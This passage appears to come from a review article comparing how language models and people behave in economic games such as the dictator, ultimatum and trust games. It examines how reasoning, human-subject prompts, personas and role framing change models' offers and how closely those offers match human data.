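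When the researchers asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices were close to random. The human-like pattern emerged in stages, as they let the model write a long answer, guided it through the payoffs step by step, and finally used Qwen to filter out answers with arithmetic errors or contradictions. They had also rewritten the human instructions repeatedly until the answers made sense given the payoffs. None of these steps used the human choices as a target, and the same procedure did not make Mistral or Qwen resemble people, so it cannot have forced the match. Still, the finding applies to Llama after prompting and filtering, and its raw answers would have led to the opposite conclusion.

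A model can also match the average in each game without reproducing how individual people choose. The original experimenters sorted their participants into types. About 17% always cooperated, 30% cooperated only when a lone cooperator would not end up with less than the other player, 20% only when defecting could not bring the highest payoff, and 21% only when cooperating ruled out the lowest payoff. The remaining 12% followed no clear rule. If that last group chose at random, about 23% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A single model can reach the same rate by varying its answers from run to run, without having anything like these separate types. Cera Palatsi and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to reproduce the population's averages.

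The Qwen model in this study is the one that kept more money than the others in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games. Results from two quite different set-ups thus suggest that it is unusually responsive to its own payoff. But the pattern does not hold for all Qwen models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of open models in repeated games, Qwen cooperated in every round. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen remained highly cooperative whether they kept the same partner or changed partners. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, even though only a lasting partner can return a favour. The study used one payoff structure and one human dataset, so it cannot show which features of the set-up caused the differences. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports disagreement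 among models from different providers and generations as well.

### What reasoning does to giving

When Llama could write out its reasoning, its choices went from nearly random to following a clear pattern. Developers now also train models to reason at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested how this affects generosity by comparing each of four direct-answering models with a reasoning model from the same family.

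Their system prompt began with "You are participating in a study", and the game text included "you are paired with another participant". In the dictator game, the model had 100 points, its partner had none, and the question was "How many points do you give to your partner?" The prompt doesn't specify the model's role, but the wording suggests a human subject. "Another participant" implies that the model is a participant too, whereas "you and a participant", in the prompt used by Einwiller and colleagues, distinguishes the model from the participant.

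Li and Shirado also used a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who would receive 200. In the public goods game, each of four players could put 100 points into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player got back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if all four contributed, each ended up with 200. Every model played every game 100 times.

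| Model | Average gift in the dictator game (standard deviation) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% (4.0) | 95% | 96% |
| o1, with reasoning | 42.0% (18.3) | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% (10.2) | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% (18.8) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% (4.3) | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 27.6% (4.2) | 0% | 0% |
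| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% (9.6) | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 32.1% (5.4) | 96% | 93% |

All four model families gave less with reasoning, by between 8 and 21 percentage points, and their average fell from 47% to 33%. Li and Shirado had no human group of their own, so the human figures here come from other studies. With reasoning, Gemini Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 gave about as much as people did in Engel (28%), while o1 and Claude still gave more. All four gave less than the 43% in the samples of Kovacs and colleagues, though o1 was only just below it.

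Similar changes in the average gift can come from very different choices, which the standard deviations help distinguish. GPT-4o gave half in 99 of 100 runs. The reasoning model o1 gave nothing in 16 runs, and its average and standard deviation are exactly what 84 gifts of half and 16 of nothing would produce. Its average was lower because it kept everything in those 16 runs, not because it gave slightly less in every run.

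DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse, matching the average human gift but not the spread of gifts. Its gifts averaged 27.6%, almost equal to the human mean, with a standard deviation of only 4.2 points. With so little variation, at most three of its 100 gifts can have been half and at most two can have been zero, whereas more than half of Engel's dictators chose one of those two amounts.

The effect on cooperation was even larger in the OpenAI and Gemini models, but Claude cooperated in more than 90% of games with or without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that generosity is not a single trait. It gave almost half in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas, even without extended reasoning. Based on its dictator games alone, one would have expected a rate closer to GPT-4o's 95%.

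Three of the four comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1, Gemini Thinking and R1 also differ from their counterparts in training. Li and Shirado assume that the models in a family share data and methods, which is plausible but hard to check. The Claude comparison isolates this effect better, because extended thinking is a setting the user can turn on in the same model. Turning it on lowered the average gift by 9 points, a clear effect but much smaller than the 21-point difference between the two DeepSeek models.

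Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in the public goods game. Cooperation was 96% when the model answered immediately. It fell by about 60% when the prompt required five or six steps of reasoning, and was 33% with fifteen steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer lowered cooperation by 58%. These tests hold the model fixed, but each changes something besides the amount of reasoning. The step-by-step version required a structured answer format, unlike the direct version. The reflection prompt included the words "consider the outcomes and respond again", which may sound like a hint that the first answer was wrong. In one example of the reasoning, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the game's instructions did not include that aim.

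The reduction in giving also affects other players. Li and Shirado had groups of four, made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it profited from others' contributions. GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds, while o1's rose somewhat. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

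GPT-4o's behaviour in other games does not fit a simple preference for equal shares. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it would accept as little as 10 points out of 100 on average, although as a dictator it gave away 50. When a partner had failed to return its generosity, it paid 6 points to take 30 from that partner in 13% of runs, but when the victim was someone else, it paid the same price to punish the offender in 98%. This looks like the behaviour of an assistant that protects others and asks little for itself. But Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in every run of both games, so the asymmetry is not typical of assistants. With reasoning, the OpenAI and Gemini models punished less in both situations, while DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less on its own behalf and slightly more on behalf of others.

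### Is there a typical level of giving?

Models that answer a dictator game directly typically give half or a little less. GPT-4o gave 49.6% in Li and Shirado's study and exactly half in Wang and colleagues' study. The small Llama that Zhang and colleagues tested gave 46.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 41%, the lowest share among the four models that answered directly in Li and Shirado's study. The range is narrow for models from competing companies, although all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

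How much a model gives still depends on the wording. Two of the studies tested Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Einwiller and colleagues asked it to divide money "between you and a participant", it often gave away most of the money. When Li and Shirado told it that it was taking part in a study with another participant, it gave 47%. This difference fits the idea that a model gives less when the prompt makes it sound like a human subject. But the evidence is weak, because the amounts, the system prompts and the form of the question also differed, and even the spelling of a currency changed how much Gemini gave.

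It is harder to name a typical level of giving for models that reason. The four averages in Li and Shirado's study range from 28% to 42%, and they reflect different patterns. For example, R1 steadily gave a little over a quarter, while o1 gave either half or nothing. Reasoning also does not always lead to smaller gifts. Grok 3 mini reasons before it answers, yet it often gave away more than half under the prompts of Einwiller and colleagues. Li and Shirado told the model that it would "earn the remaining points" and mentioned "preferable strategies", although a dictator needs no strategy. A model that reasons has more opportunity to act on such cues, so this prompt may explain part of the fall in giving. Running Grok 3 mini on Li and Shirado's wording, and o1 on that of Einwiller and colleagues, would be an inexpensive way to test this.

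## Does telling a model to answer as a human make its choices human-like?

A human-subject prompt specifies who "you" refers to, which many of the prompts discussed so far left open. If it works, the model's answers should become more like people's, in their average or in their whole distribution. The treatment effect may also match, meaning that a change in the experiment, such as a larger sum of money, shifts the model's answers as much as it shifts people's. The model may also choose what one particular person chose.

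A model can match humans in one of these respects without matching them in another. If it always gives $10 more than people do, its average is wrong, but its treatment effects can still be right. That would be enough for many economists, who often run experiments to find out what effect a change has. Horton and colleagues' view that language models are implicit computational models of humans could therefore be right for some purposes and wrong for others.

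### One sentence in the prompt

Polachek and colleagues tested a human-subject prompt that was about as short as possible. They reused an ultimatum game that Andersen and others had run in villages in northeast India, where low wages made very high stakes affordable. Those stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local pay. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the original instructions and stakes, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. They also told the models that the player already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered every version 150 times between February 2025 and January 2026.

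The researchers ran the game with and without an extra sentence, "Respond as if you are human", just before the request for a number. Their appendix shows that both versions of the prompt already open with "Respond to the following prompt as if you are human". The comparison therefore measures the effect of repeating the instruction. The study's dictator game prompt also opens with this instruction, so none of the results show how the models play as assistants.

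| Player | Average offer with the instruction given once | Estimated change when the prompt repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | +0.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | −7 points |
| GPT-4o | 34% | +5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | −2.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 23% | +15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | +21 points |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | +30 points |
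| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | +8 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | +3 points |

The averages cover the four stakes that people also played. The model names come from the paper's main text, but its appendix lists GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1, so it is unclear which versions the researchers ran.

With a single instruction, only Opus 4.1 and GPT-4 made offers close to the human average. Repeating the instruction raised both models' offers to almost 40%, about twice the human average, and moved Kimi K1.5's from far below the average to far above it. The repetition brought DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 closer to the human average, but it generally raised offers whether or not they were already too high.

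The human average of 19% is unusually low. Proposers in other ultimatum games offer about 40%. Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to draw out low offers, explaining that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the lowest possible offer earns the proposer the most. Seven of the ten models offered between about 30% and 46% on average when the prompt told them twice to be human. The word "human" may have led them to reproduce the usual result of the ultimatum game rather than what people offer after reading these instructions.

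DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives some support to this reading. In one game with 20 rupees to split, it mentioned that proposers in real experiments offer 30–40%, that the instructions favoured offering 1 rupee, and that the user might want the game-theory answer. It went back and forth between these considerations many times before offering 5 rupees. Its most common offer across its games was 1 rupee.

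### Reactions to a change in the game

As the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, people's average offer fell from 24% to 12%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily, but they started at 6% and ended at almost nothing. GPT-4's offers rose from 17% at 20 rupees to 32% at 2,000, then fell. Opus 4.1 offered 37% of 200 rupees but only 8% of 2,000. No motive, selfish or generous, seems to explain such jumps.

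When the prompt repeated the instruction to be human, Sonnet 4.5's average offer moved closer to that of people, but the model stopped reacting to anything the researchers varied. It offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs, whatever the stake and whatever the player already owned.

Existing wealth made no clear difference to people's offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave the player 493 rupees. GPT-4 offered 15 percentage points less. If anything, richer players might be expected to be more generous.

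The researchers also took away the responder's right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. People usually give less when the responder cannot refuse. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 also gave less, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo at all but the largest stake. The other five models gave more. GPT-4, for example, offered less than a quarter when the responder could refuse and leave both players with nothing, but gave almost half when the responder had no say. Andersen and colleagues did not run a dictator game, so there are no human figures for these exact instructions.

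A more specific role did not help make models' choices human-like in an earlier study by the same researchers. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma that 162 Japanese students had already played. Each player could keep a sum of 100, 200 or 400 yen or send it to the other, who then received double. The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. The models' prompt began "Imagine you are a Japanese college student", and each model simulated 400 students, who each played once at every stake.

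None of the four models reproduced the fall in cooperation. From the smallest stake to the largest, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate rose from 53% to 64% and Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 57% to 65%. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in fewer than 10% of games at every stake.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, regardless of the stakes. Polachek and colleagues discovered this only because they ran the games in four different orders. If they had always started with 100 yen and ended with 400, cooperation would have fallen as the stakes rose, as it did among the students, and they could have reported a successful replication. In the reverse order, the same models seemed to cooperate more when more money was at stake.

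### Described people

Perhaps "human" is too vague, and a model needs to be told which human to play. An early study with personas was encouraging. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. GPT-4 and several older models then played these people in a trust game with $10, and in a version where the recipient could not send anything back. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games shows how far the sender is counting on a return.

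On average, people sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 when no return was possible. GPT-4's personas sent $6.90 and $6.30. Xie and colleagues treat this drop as one of several signs that GPT-4 is highly aligned with human trust behaviour. The drop is in the right direction, but at $0.60 it is only a quarter of the $2.40 drop among people. Nearly all of what the personas sent did not depend on the chance of getting money back. A researcher who used them to estimate how much expected returns matter would have greatly underestimated the effect, even though their average in the trust game was only 15% too high.

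Ma tested a much wider variety of personas on ten models: GPT-4o and various sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100 to keep or share. In some trials the dictator could also take money from the other player. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet after the game. Ma kept only the trials in which the model worked out the resulting payoffs correctly. These made up 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the results for Qwen2.5-7B come from a small and possibly unusual subset of its trials.

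Despite the variety of personas, most models' gifts bunched at nothing and at half. Ma contrasts this with people, whose gifts cover the whole range. Nothing and half were also the most common gifts in Engel's data, but 42% of the dictators there gave some other amount short of everything, which the models seldom did. In Ma's game, unlike the standard one, the recipient already has money, so one would not expect the shares to match Engel's exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had the smoothest spread, though it still did not look like that of people.

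Ma also checked whether 14 features of the person and the situation, such as education, income, personality type and friendship, shifted gifts in the direction that human studies report. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of the 14, and GPT-4o on only 2. No demographic trait moved GPT-4o's gifts in the human direction, and personality type made no significant difference. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model that Ma added as a check, was no more human-like than the others.

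The situation affected the models more reliably than the persona did. Most of them gave more to friends and less when the rules allowed taking, and eight of the ten gave more to strangers they would meet later. The prompt "you two will meet after this game" gives a reason to be generous, but with "you have a bachelor's degree" the model has to infer what difference a degree makes. The human findings on traits are also less settled than a list of expected directions suggests. Ma points out that they come largely from Western, educated and relatively rich populations.

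Ma counts a model as matching humans on a feature if its effect is statistically significant and in the right direction, whatever its size. A model could therefore score 10 out of 14 with effects several times too large or too small, as the trust games of Xie and colleagues illustrate.

In a second set of trials, the models predicted what the described person would do instead of playing that person. The predictions were not much better, which suggests that poor role-play is not the only problem. GPT-4o matched on 4 features instead of 2, and Llama 3.1 405B again matched on 10. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o describes people's answers much better than it acts them out, but they asked for a whole distribution in one reply, while Ma asked about one person at a time. A model may estimate fairly well how many people give nothing without being able to predict which people they are.

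### Measured traits and life stories

Xie and colleagues and Ma invented their personas, and age, job and income are weak predictors of how someone plays a bargaining game. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino therefore used measurements of real people in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025). In an earlier survey, 1,000 Americans had made choices for real money, which economists used to score them on 21 traits, including altruism, patience, trust and risk aversion. Each simulated player received one person's scores, along with that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. It then played the ultimatum game over 100 coins worth ten cents each.

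Without a profile, GPT-4o made offers centred on 40 coins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's offers peaked at 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always offered 40. As responders, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and those of people in a large set of classroom experiments. The table gives the better result from two kinds of profile, one with all 21 traits and one with six.

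| Model | Distance for offers, without and with a profile | Distance for responses, without and with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 → 1.08 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 → 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.08 |

The distance shrank by about 60–70% for responses but only by 14–33% for offers. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that this is because a responder only has to judge an offer, while a proposer also has to anticipate what someone else will accept. Another, simpler explanation is that the traits include dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish, which nearly tells the model whether this person would refuse a low offer. The traits are a much less direct guide to how many coins the person would propose.

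Part of the improvement may also come from variety among the profiles rather than their content. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so without a profile all 1,000 players received the same prompt and should have given almost the same answer. Any text that differed from player to player could have widened the spread of answers and brought it closer to people's. Testing profiles with meaningless traits would show how much of the improvement comes from variety alone. The researchers also could not check whether each player's choices matched those of a person with the same traits, because they had trait measurements from one group of people and ultimatum game results from another.

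In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) went furthest in giving the model a human identity. They used base models, which have no assistant character. They interviewed a base model about its life, using questions from a large American interview project, and its answers in each interview formed a long life story. An assistant model removed stories that contradicted themselves or drifted into things like computer code. For each participant in a real experiment, the researchers picked the story with the most similar demographics and added the game's original instructions to the end.

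The interviewer in the text also asks what year it is, and the text gives the year of the human study as the answer. The prompts repeat the person's identity and party, and a consistency check removes implausible answers.

The experiments being simulated measured how much more US Democrats and Republicans give to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other. The table shows this gap in two dictator games, averaged over both parties, for the base version of Mistral-Small.

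| Player | Gap in the 2014 game | Gap in the 2019 game |
|---|---|---|
| Life stories only | $0.33 | $1.14 |
| With the year | $0.14 | $1.25 |
| With consistency checks | $0.41 | $1.62 |
| With both | $0.72 | $2.38 |
| People | $0.67 | $2.40 |

With both steps, the simulated gaps come close to the human ones. In two trust games, the simulated gap was $0.94 against $0.93 among people in 2015, and $1.75 against $1.94 in 2019. Moon and colleagues write that either step by itself improves the match, but the year alone made it worse in the 2014 game. The life stories also helped, since the same base models' gaps were usually further from people's when the models received only a list of demographic answers.

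In the 2014 game, the simulated amounts matched the real ones less closely than these gaps did. Simulated Republicans gave $3.95 to fellow Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats, while real ones gave $3.21 and $2.56. Simulated Democrats also gave too much. The model thus got the treatment effect nearly right but overstated giving by roughly 20–30%. In the 2019 game, the simulated amounts were also close to the real ones.

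A simulation that reproduces treatment effects can also suggest why two experiments disagree. The gap among human participants was more than three times as large in 2019 as in 2014, and the researchers who ran the later study thought growing hostility between the parties was the reason. Moon and colleagues swapped the year, the wording of the instructions and the pool of participants between the two simulated studies. Changing the wording widened the gap by $1.18 and changing the year widened it by $0.40, while changing the pool had almost no effect. The later instructions ended with a reminder in bold type of the other player's party.

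That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the swapped versions with people. The base models' training text may also have included the published studies, which makes the close match weaker evidence.

### One person at a time

To test whether a model can stand in for an individual, researchers need the profile and the choices of the same person. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, had both for 522 Koreans in their thirties. Participants read about a concert and an art exhibition rather than playing a classic game. They said whether they would go at the regular price, whether they would go if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B received each person's answers to 65 questions about background, education and taste in the arts, then answered the attendance and price questions in that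 person's place.

No model got all the answers right for more than 5% of the people. This is a strict standard, because a price that is slightly off counts as wrong, and the study does not report how often people would repeat their own answers exactly. But the models also did poorly on the simpler question of whether someone would attend at the regular price. They were right in about 60–62% of cases for the concert and 38–66% for the exhibition, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

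Choi and colleagues conclude that the models do better for groups. They calculated how each personal characteristic was related to the amounts people would pay and checked whether the relationship had the same direction in the models' answers. It did for 55–66% of the characteristics, again not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share rose to 72–86% when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with the person's real answers. The better group result therefore depends partly on having data from the people the model is supposed to replace.

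When given the real earlier answers, Qwen named exactly the right price for the concert in 34% of cases instead of 10%, but its prices bunched more tightly, while the participants' prices varied widely. As in the Turing test of Mei and colleagues, a model can score well by always naming the most popular answer, so better accuracy for individuals can come with a less human-like distribution.

More elaborate prompts brought no consistent gain. Step-by-step reasoning, a search for the relevant parts of the profile and examples from similar people all left the share of complete matches below 5%. Rewriting the 65 answers as a biography lowered GPT-4o's share from 4.0% to 0.2%. Life stories were successful in the study by Moon and colleagues, but those stories added a great deal of detail and went to base models, while Choi and colleagues gave assistant models the same facts in a different form.

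A researcher without human data on the same individuals might ask the model beforehand how its personas will behave. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether such predictions are reliable. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age, education and openness would affect how much someone sends in a trust game. The same models then played the investor as 50 different personas. The researchers compared the predicted ranking of the persona groups with their ranking in the games, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

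When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller one. All three correctly predicted the order for openness but greatly overestimated its effect. For education, the larger Llama's predicted order was closer to the reverse of what its personas did (a correlation of −0.6). Explaining the rules of the game before asking for predictions did not make them more accurate overall. Individual correlations are unreliable with only 50 personas and a few groups per trait, but there are too many mismatches to dismiss.

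Mannekote and colleagues then put the model's own predictions into the role-play prompt. The correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Llama and from 0.4 to 1 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.4 to about 0 for Gemma. When they inserted a slightly altered ranking instead, none of the models followed it well, and the correlations with it were 0.3 at most. So if a researcher knows from human data that, say, older people send more, writing this into the prompt may not be enough to make the personas behave that way.

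## What changes when only the role in the prompt changes?

The effect of a role is easiest to see when the same model plays the same game in several roles. Two recent studies come close to this design. In both, some models' average offers differ by more than 40 percentage points between roles, while others' barely change. But neither study compares an ordinary human-subject prompt with an explicit assistant prompt, and both change other things along with the role.

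### Advisor, player and "Player A"

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models in an unusual version of the dictator game. The first player offers a share of a pot and the second accepts or refuses, as in the ultimatum game, but if the second refuses, the first keeps the whole pot. As in the standard dictator game, the second player therefore cannot punish a low offer.

The models received this game in three forms. The advisor prompt describes Player A and Player B and asks the model to help Player A choose an offer. A second prompt addresses the model directly, as in an ordinary chat, and says that a pot "must be divided between us". The third also describes Player A and Player B but tells the model it is Player A.

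Cook and colleagues report regression coefficients, with the advisor's offer as the baseline. Adding another role's coefficient, positive or negative, to the baseline gives the offer in that role. For Llama 4 Scout, the baseline is 0.011 and the coefficient for direct address is 0.453, so the model offered about 46% when addressed directly.

| Model | As advisor | Addressed directly | As "Player A" |
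|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for answers without a written rationale. Asking for one changed the average by at most 6 percentage points, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Each model gave only about 120 answers, roughly 40 per role. Several models' offers clustered near nothing and near half, so Mistral Small 3.1's average of 16% could mean that it offered half in about a third of its answers and nothing in the rest.

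The largest gaps in the table are between advising and playing, but those prompts differ in more than the role. The advisor prompt ends with a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, while the other two prompts state no goal. Given that goal, an offer near zero is the correct answer. Scout's 1% may therefore show that it follows instructions, and is weak evidence of what it would advise without a stated goal. More surprisingly, OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended offering about half.

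Some of the other prompts ask for advice without stating a goal, though they also change the story. In one, the user has brought yen home from Japan and asks what discount to offer an acquaintance who wants to buy them. If the acquaintance declines, the user can exchange the yen at full value, so the payoffs are the same as before. Phi 4 suggested a discount of 53% and OLMo 2 suggested 39%, while the two Phi 4 reasoning models suggested 13–16% and Gemma 3 suggested none. The reasoning models suggested even less than in the original game, so the reminder about points is probably not the only reason for the low suggestions. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed the discount by at most about 2 percentage points.

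Another pair of prompts comes close to separating what someone *should* do from what they *will* do. One asks the model to help a landlord decide on a rent reduction, and in the other the tenant asks how large a reduction to expect. If the labels in the results tables match the prompts, as they seem to, the two Phi 4 reasoning models and Gemma 3 gave nearly the same figure for both. Phi 4 advised a reduction of 16% but predicted 6%, and OLMo 2 advised 22% but predicted 6%. Gemma 3's figures were 12–13%, so its zeros in the table are specific to that game.

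### Is the model pleasing the user?

The two playing roles make a fairer comparison because neither prompt includes a goal. But the recipient changes along with the role. It is the user when the prompt addresses the model directly, since the offer is "to me", and a stranger in the "Player A" version. A large offer to the user could therefore come from generosity or from the assistant's tendency to please the person it is talking to.

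If pleasing the user were the main cause, offers should be higher under direct address. As this predicts, Llama 4 Maverick offered the user 18 points more than it offered Player B, and Phi 4 offered 9 points more. But the two Mistral Small models offered the user 22 and 28 points less, and the two Phi 4 reasoning models offered 8 and 12 points less. In these four models, any tendency to favour the user was too weak to outweigh the other effects of changing the role. It may still have raised their offers somewhat, but the study can't test this because it has no version in which the model is addressed directly and divides the pot with someone other than the user.

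A control game suggests that a new role does more than add noise. In the "pie game", the first player divides the pot and the second chooses which part to take, so an equal split is both the fairest choice and the most profitable one. All eight models that played it stayed near half, and changing the role moved no model's average by more than about 4 points. The role made a large difference only in the game where the fairest offer differs from the most profitable one.

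Some of the written rationales raise doubts about whether the models understood that game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted, which matters in an ultimatum game but not here. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered next to nothing, betting that the user would accept "something rather than nothing", although a refusal would have given Gemma the whole pot. The game reads exactly like the ultimatum game until its last rule, so some models may have played it as one.

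### A formula for fairness, and whom it describes

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly the models dislike unequal outcomes. They adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. If *p* is the share offered, its value to the first player is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the money kept, the second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for giving away more than half. (Fehr and Schmidt used *α* and *β* the other way round.) A player who offers nothing gets a value of 1 − *α*, and one who offers half gets 0.5, so offering half is better than offering nothing when *α* is above 0.5 and worse when it is below. Offers in between can be best only if *α* is exactly 0.5. Otherwise, the formula can explain them only as random variation.

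The probability of an offer is proportional to *e*<sup>*v*(*p*)/*λ*</sup>, where *λ* works like a language model's temperature. Cook and colleagues chose the values of *α*, *β* and *λ* that made the observed offers most likely.

The paper reports its estimates as logarithms. Converted back, *α* is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models with an estimate. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. The paper's human benchmarks are about 0.42 for *α* and 0.49 for *β*. It is unclear whether these benchmarks account for the swapped letters, but both are below 0.5, so either way most of the models look more averse than people to keeping the larger share. The estimate for Scout is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 14.

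Cook and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences in this game are consistent, because offers do not depend on the size of the pot. But offers do depend on the role. The estimates describe a model in the role of Player A. For Mistral Small 3.1, they imply that an offer of half is about 33 times as likely as an offer of nothing. The same model recommended offering about 1% when it was an advisor and offered 16% when the prompt addressed it directly. Fitting the formula to its advice would have produced an *α* below 0.5, which describes a selfish player. And if some offers of half came from a mistaken fear of refusal, *α* measures that mistake as well as any aversion to inequality.

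The researchers could also shift the offers without changing the game's text. They measured the difference in a model's internal activity between system prompts that described it as "a rationally optimizing agent" and as "a fair and equitable agent". Adding this difference to the model's activity at different strengths pushed offers towards nothing or towards half. This worked even on Gemma 3, though only at extreme strengths. A description of the player's character thus corresponds to a pattern of internal activity that can change the choice by itself.

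### Adding a person to the prompt

The same study comes closest to a human-subject prompt in its persona tests. Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a public collection of fictional Americans, with details such as age, job, education and home town. In their printed example, the system prompt first describes the model as a helpful assistant and then instructs it to think like a 54-year-old secretary. The game is the directly addressed version, so the recipient is still the user.

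Each model except the two Llamas and Mistral Small 3.1 gave about 25,000 answers, or more than 400 per persona, which is enough to separate differences between personas from variation among one persona's answers. A regression on the persona and its place in the prompt explained about 65% of the variation in offers in Gemma 3 and between 1% and 6% in the other six models. Nearly all the variation in those six was between repeated answers by the same simulated person.

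Part of Gemma's 65% could come from the placement of the description, since moving it between the system prompt and the user's message changed the average offer by almost 19 points. But even with the placement fixed, the persona's traits explained 70% of the variation when the description was in the system prompt and 50% when it was in the user's message.

Gemma 3 also gave more with a persona. It had offered nothing in all three original roles, but with a persona it usually offered something, though often less than other models did. A human role therefore changed the model's choices even though the game's wording stayed the same. This does not establish that the choices became more human-like, because a high percentage shows only that the personas differed from one another, not that they differed as real secretaries and engineers do.

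In the other models, a persona tended to change the reasons given for an offer more than the offer itself. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, correctly noted that a refusal would leave her with everything. It still offered 45%, citing an accountant's respect for balance and professional values.

### Playing for itself or advising a human

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, compared a model that plays the ultimatum game on its own behalf with one that advises a human. They also varied the stakes, from $10 to $10,000, and whether the responder was a person or another AI. They tested each role with each kind of responder, so the effect of the role can be measured separately for human and AI responders. These four combinations cover four of the twelve cells in the crossed design described earlier, though in a different game.

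When the model plays for itself, a short prompt gives it $10 to distribute "between yourself and another artificial intelligence model", or a person, and it states how much it proposes. When it acts as an advisor, an equally short prompt describes a user who needs help with "an economic problem", has $10 to distribute and wants to know how much to propose. The phrase "another artificial intelligence model" also identifies the model itself as an AI, which most prompts without a human role do not do.

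The paper's simplest comparison treats the effect of the role as the same for both kinds of responder. On that estimate, Llama 3.3 70B proposed 92% of $10 to another AI when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a human. Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B barely changed. A more detailed regression in the paper makes it possible to recover the average offers for each kind of responder:

| Model | Overall effect of advising | Offer to an AI, for itself → as advisor | Offer to a human, for itself → as advisor |
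|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −72 points | 97% → 3% | 73% → 18% |
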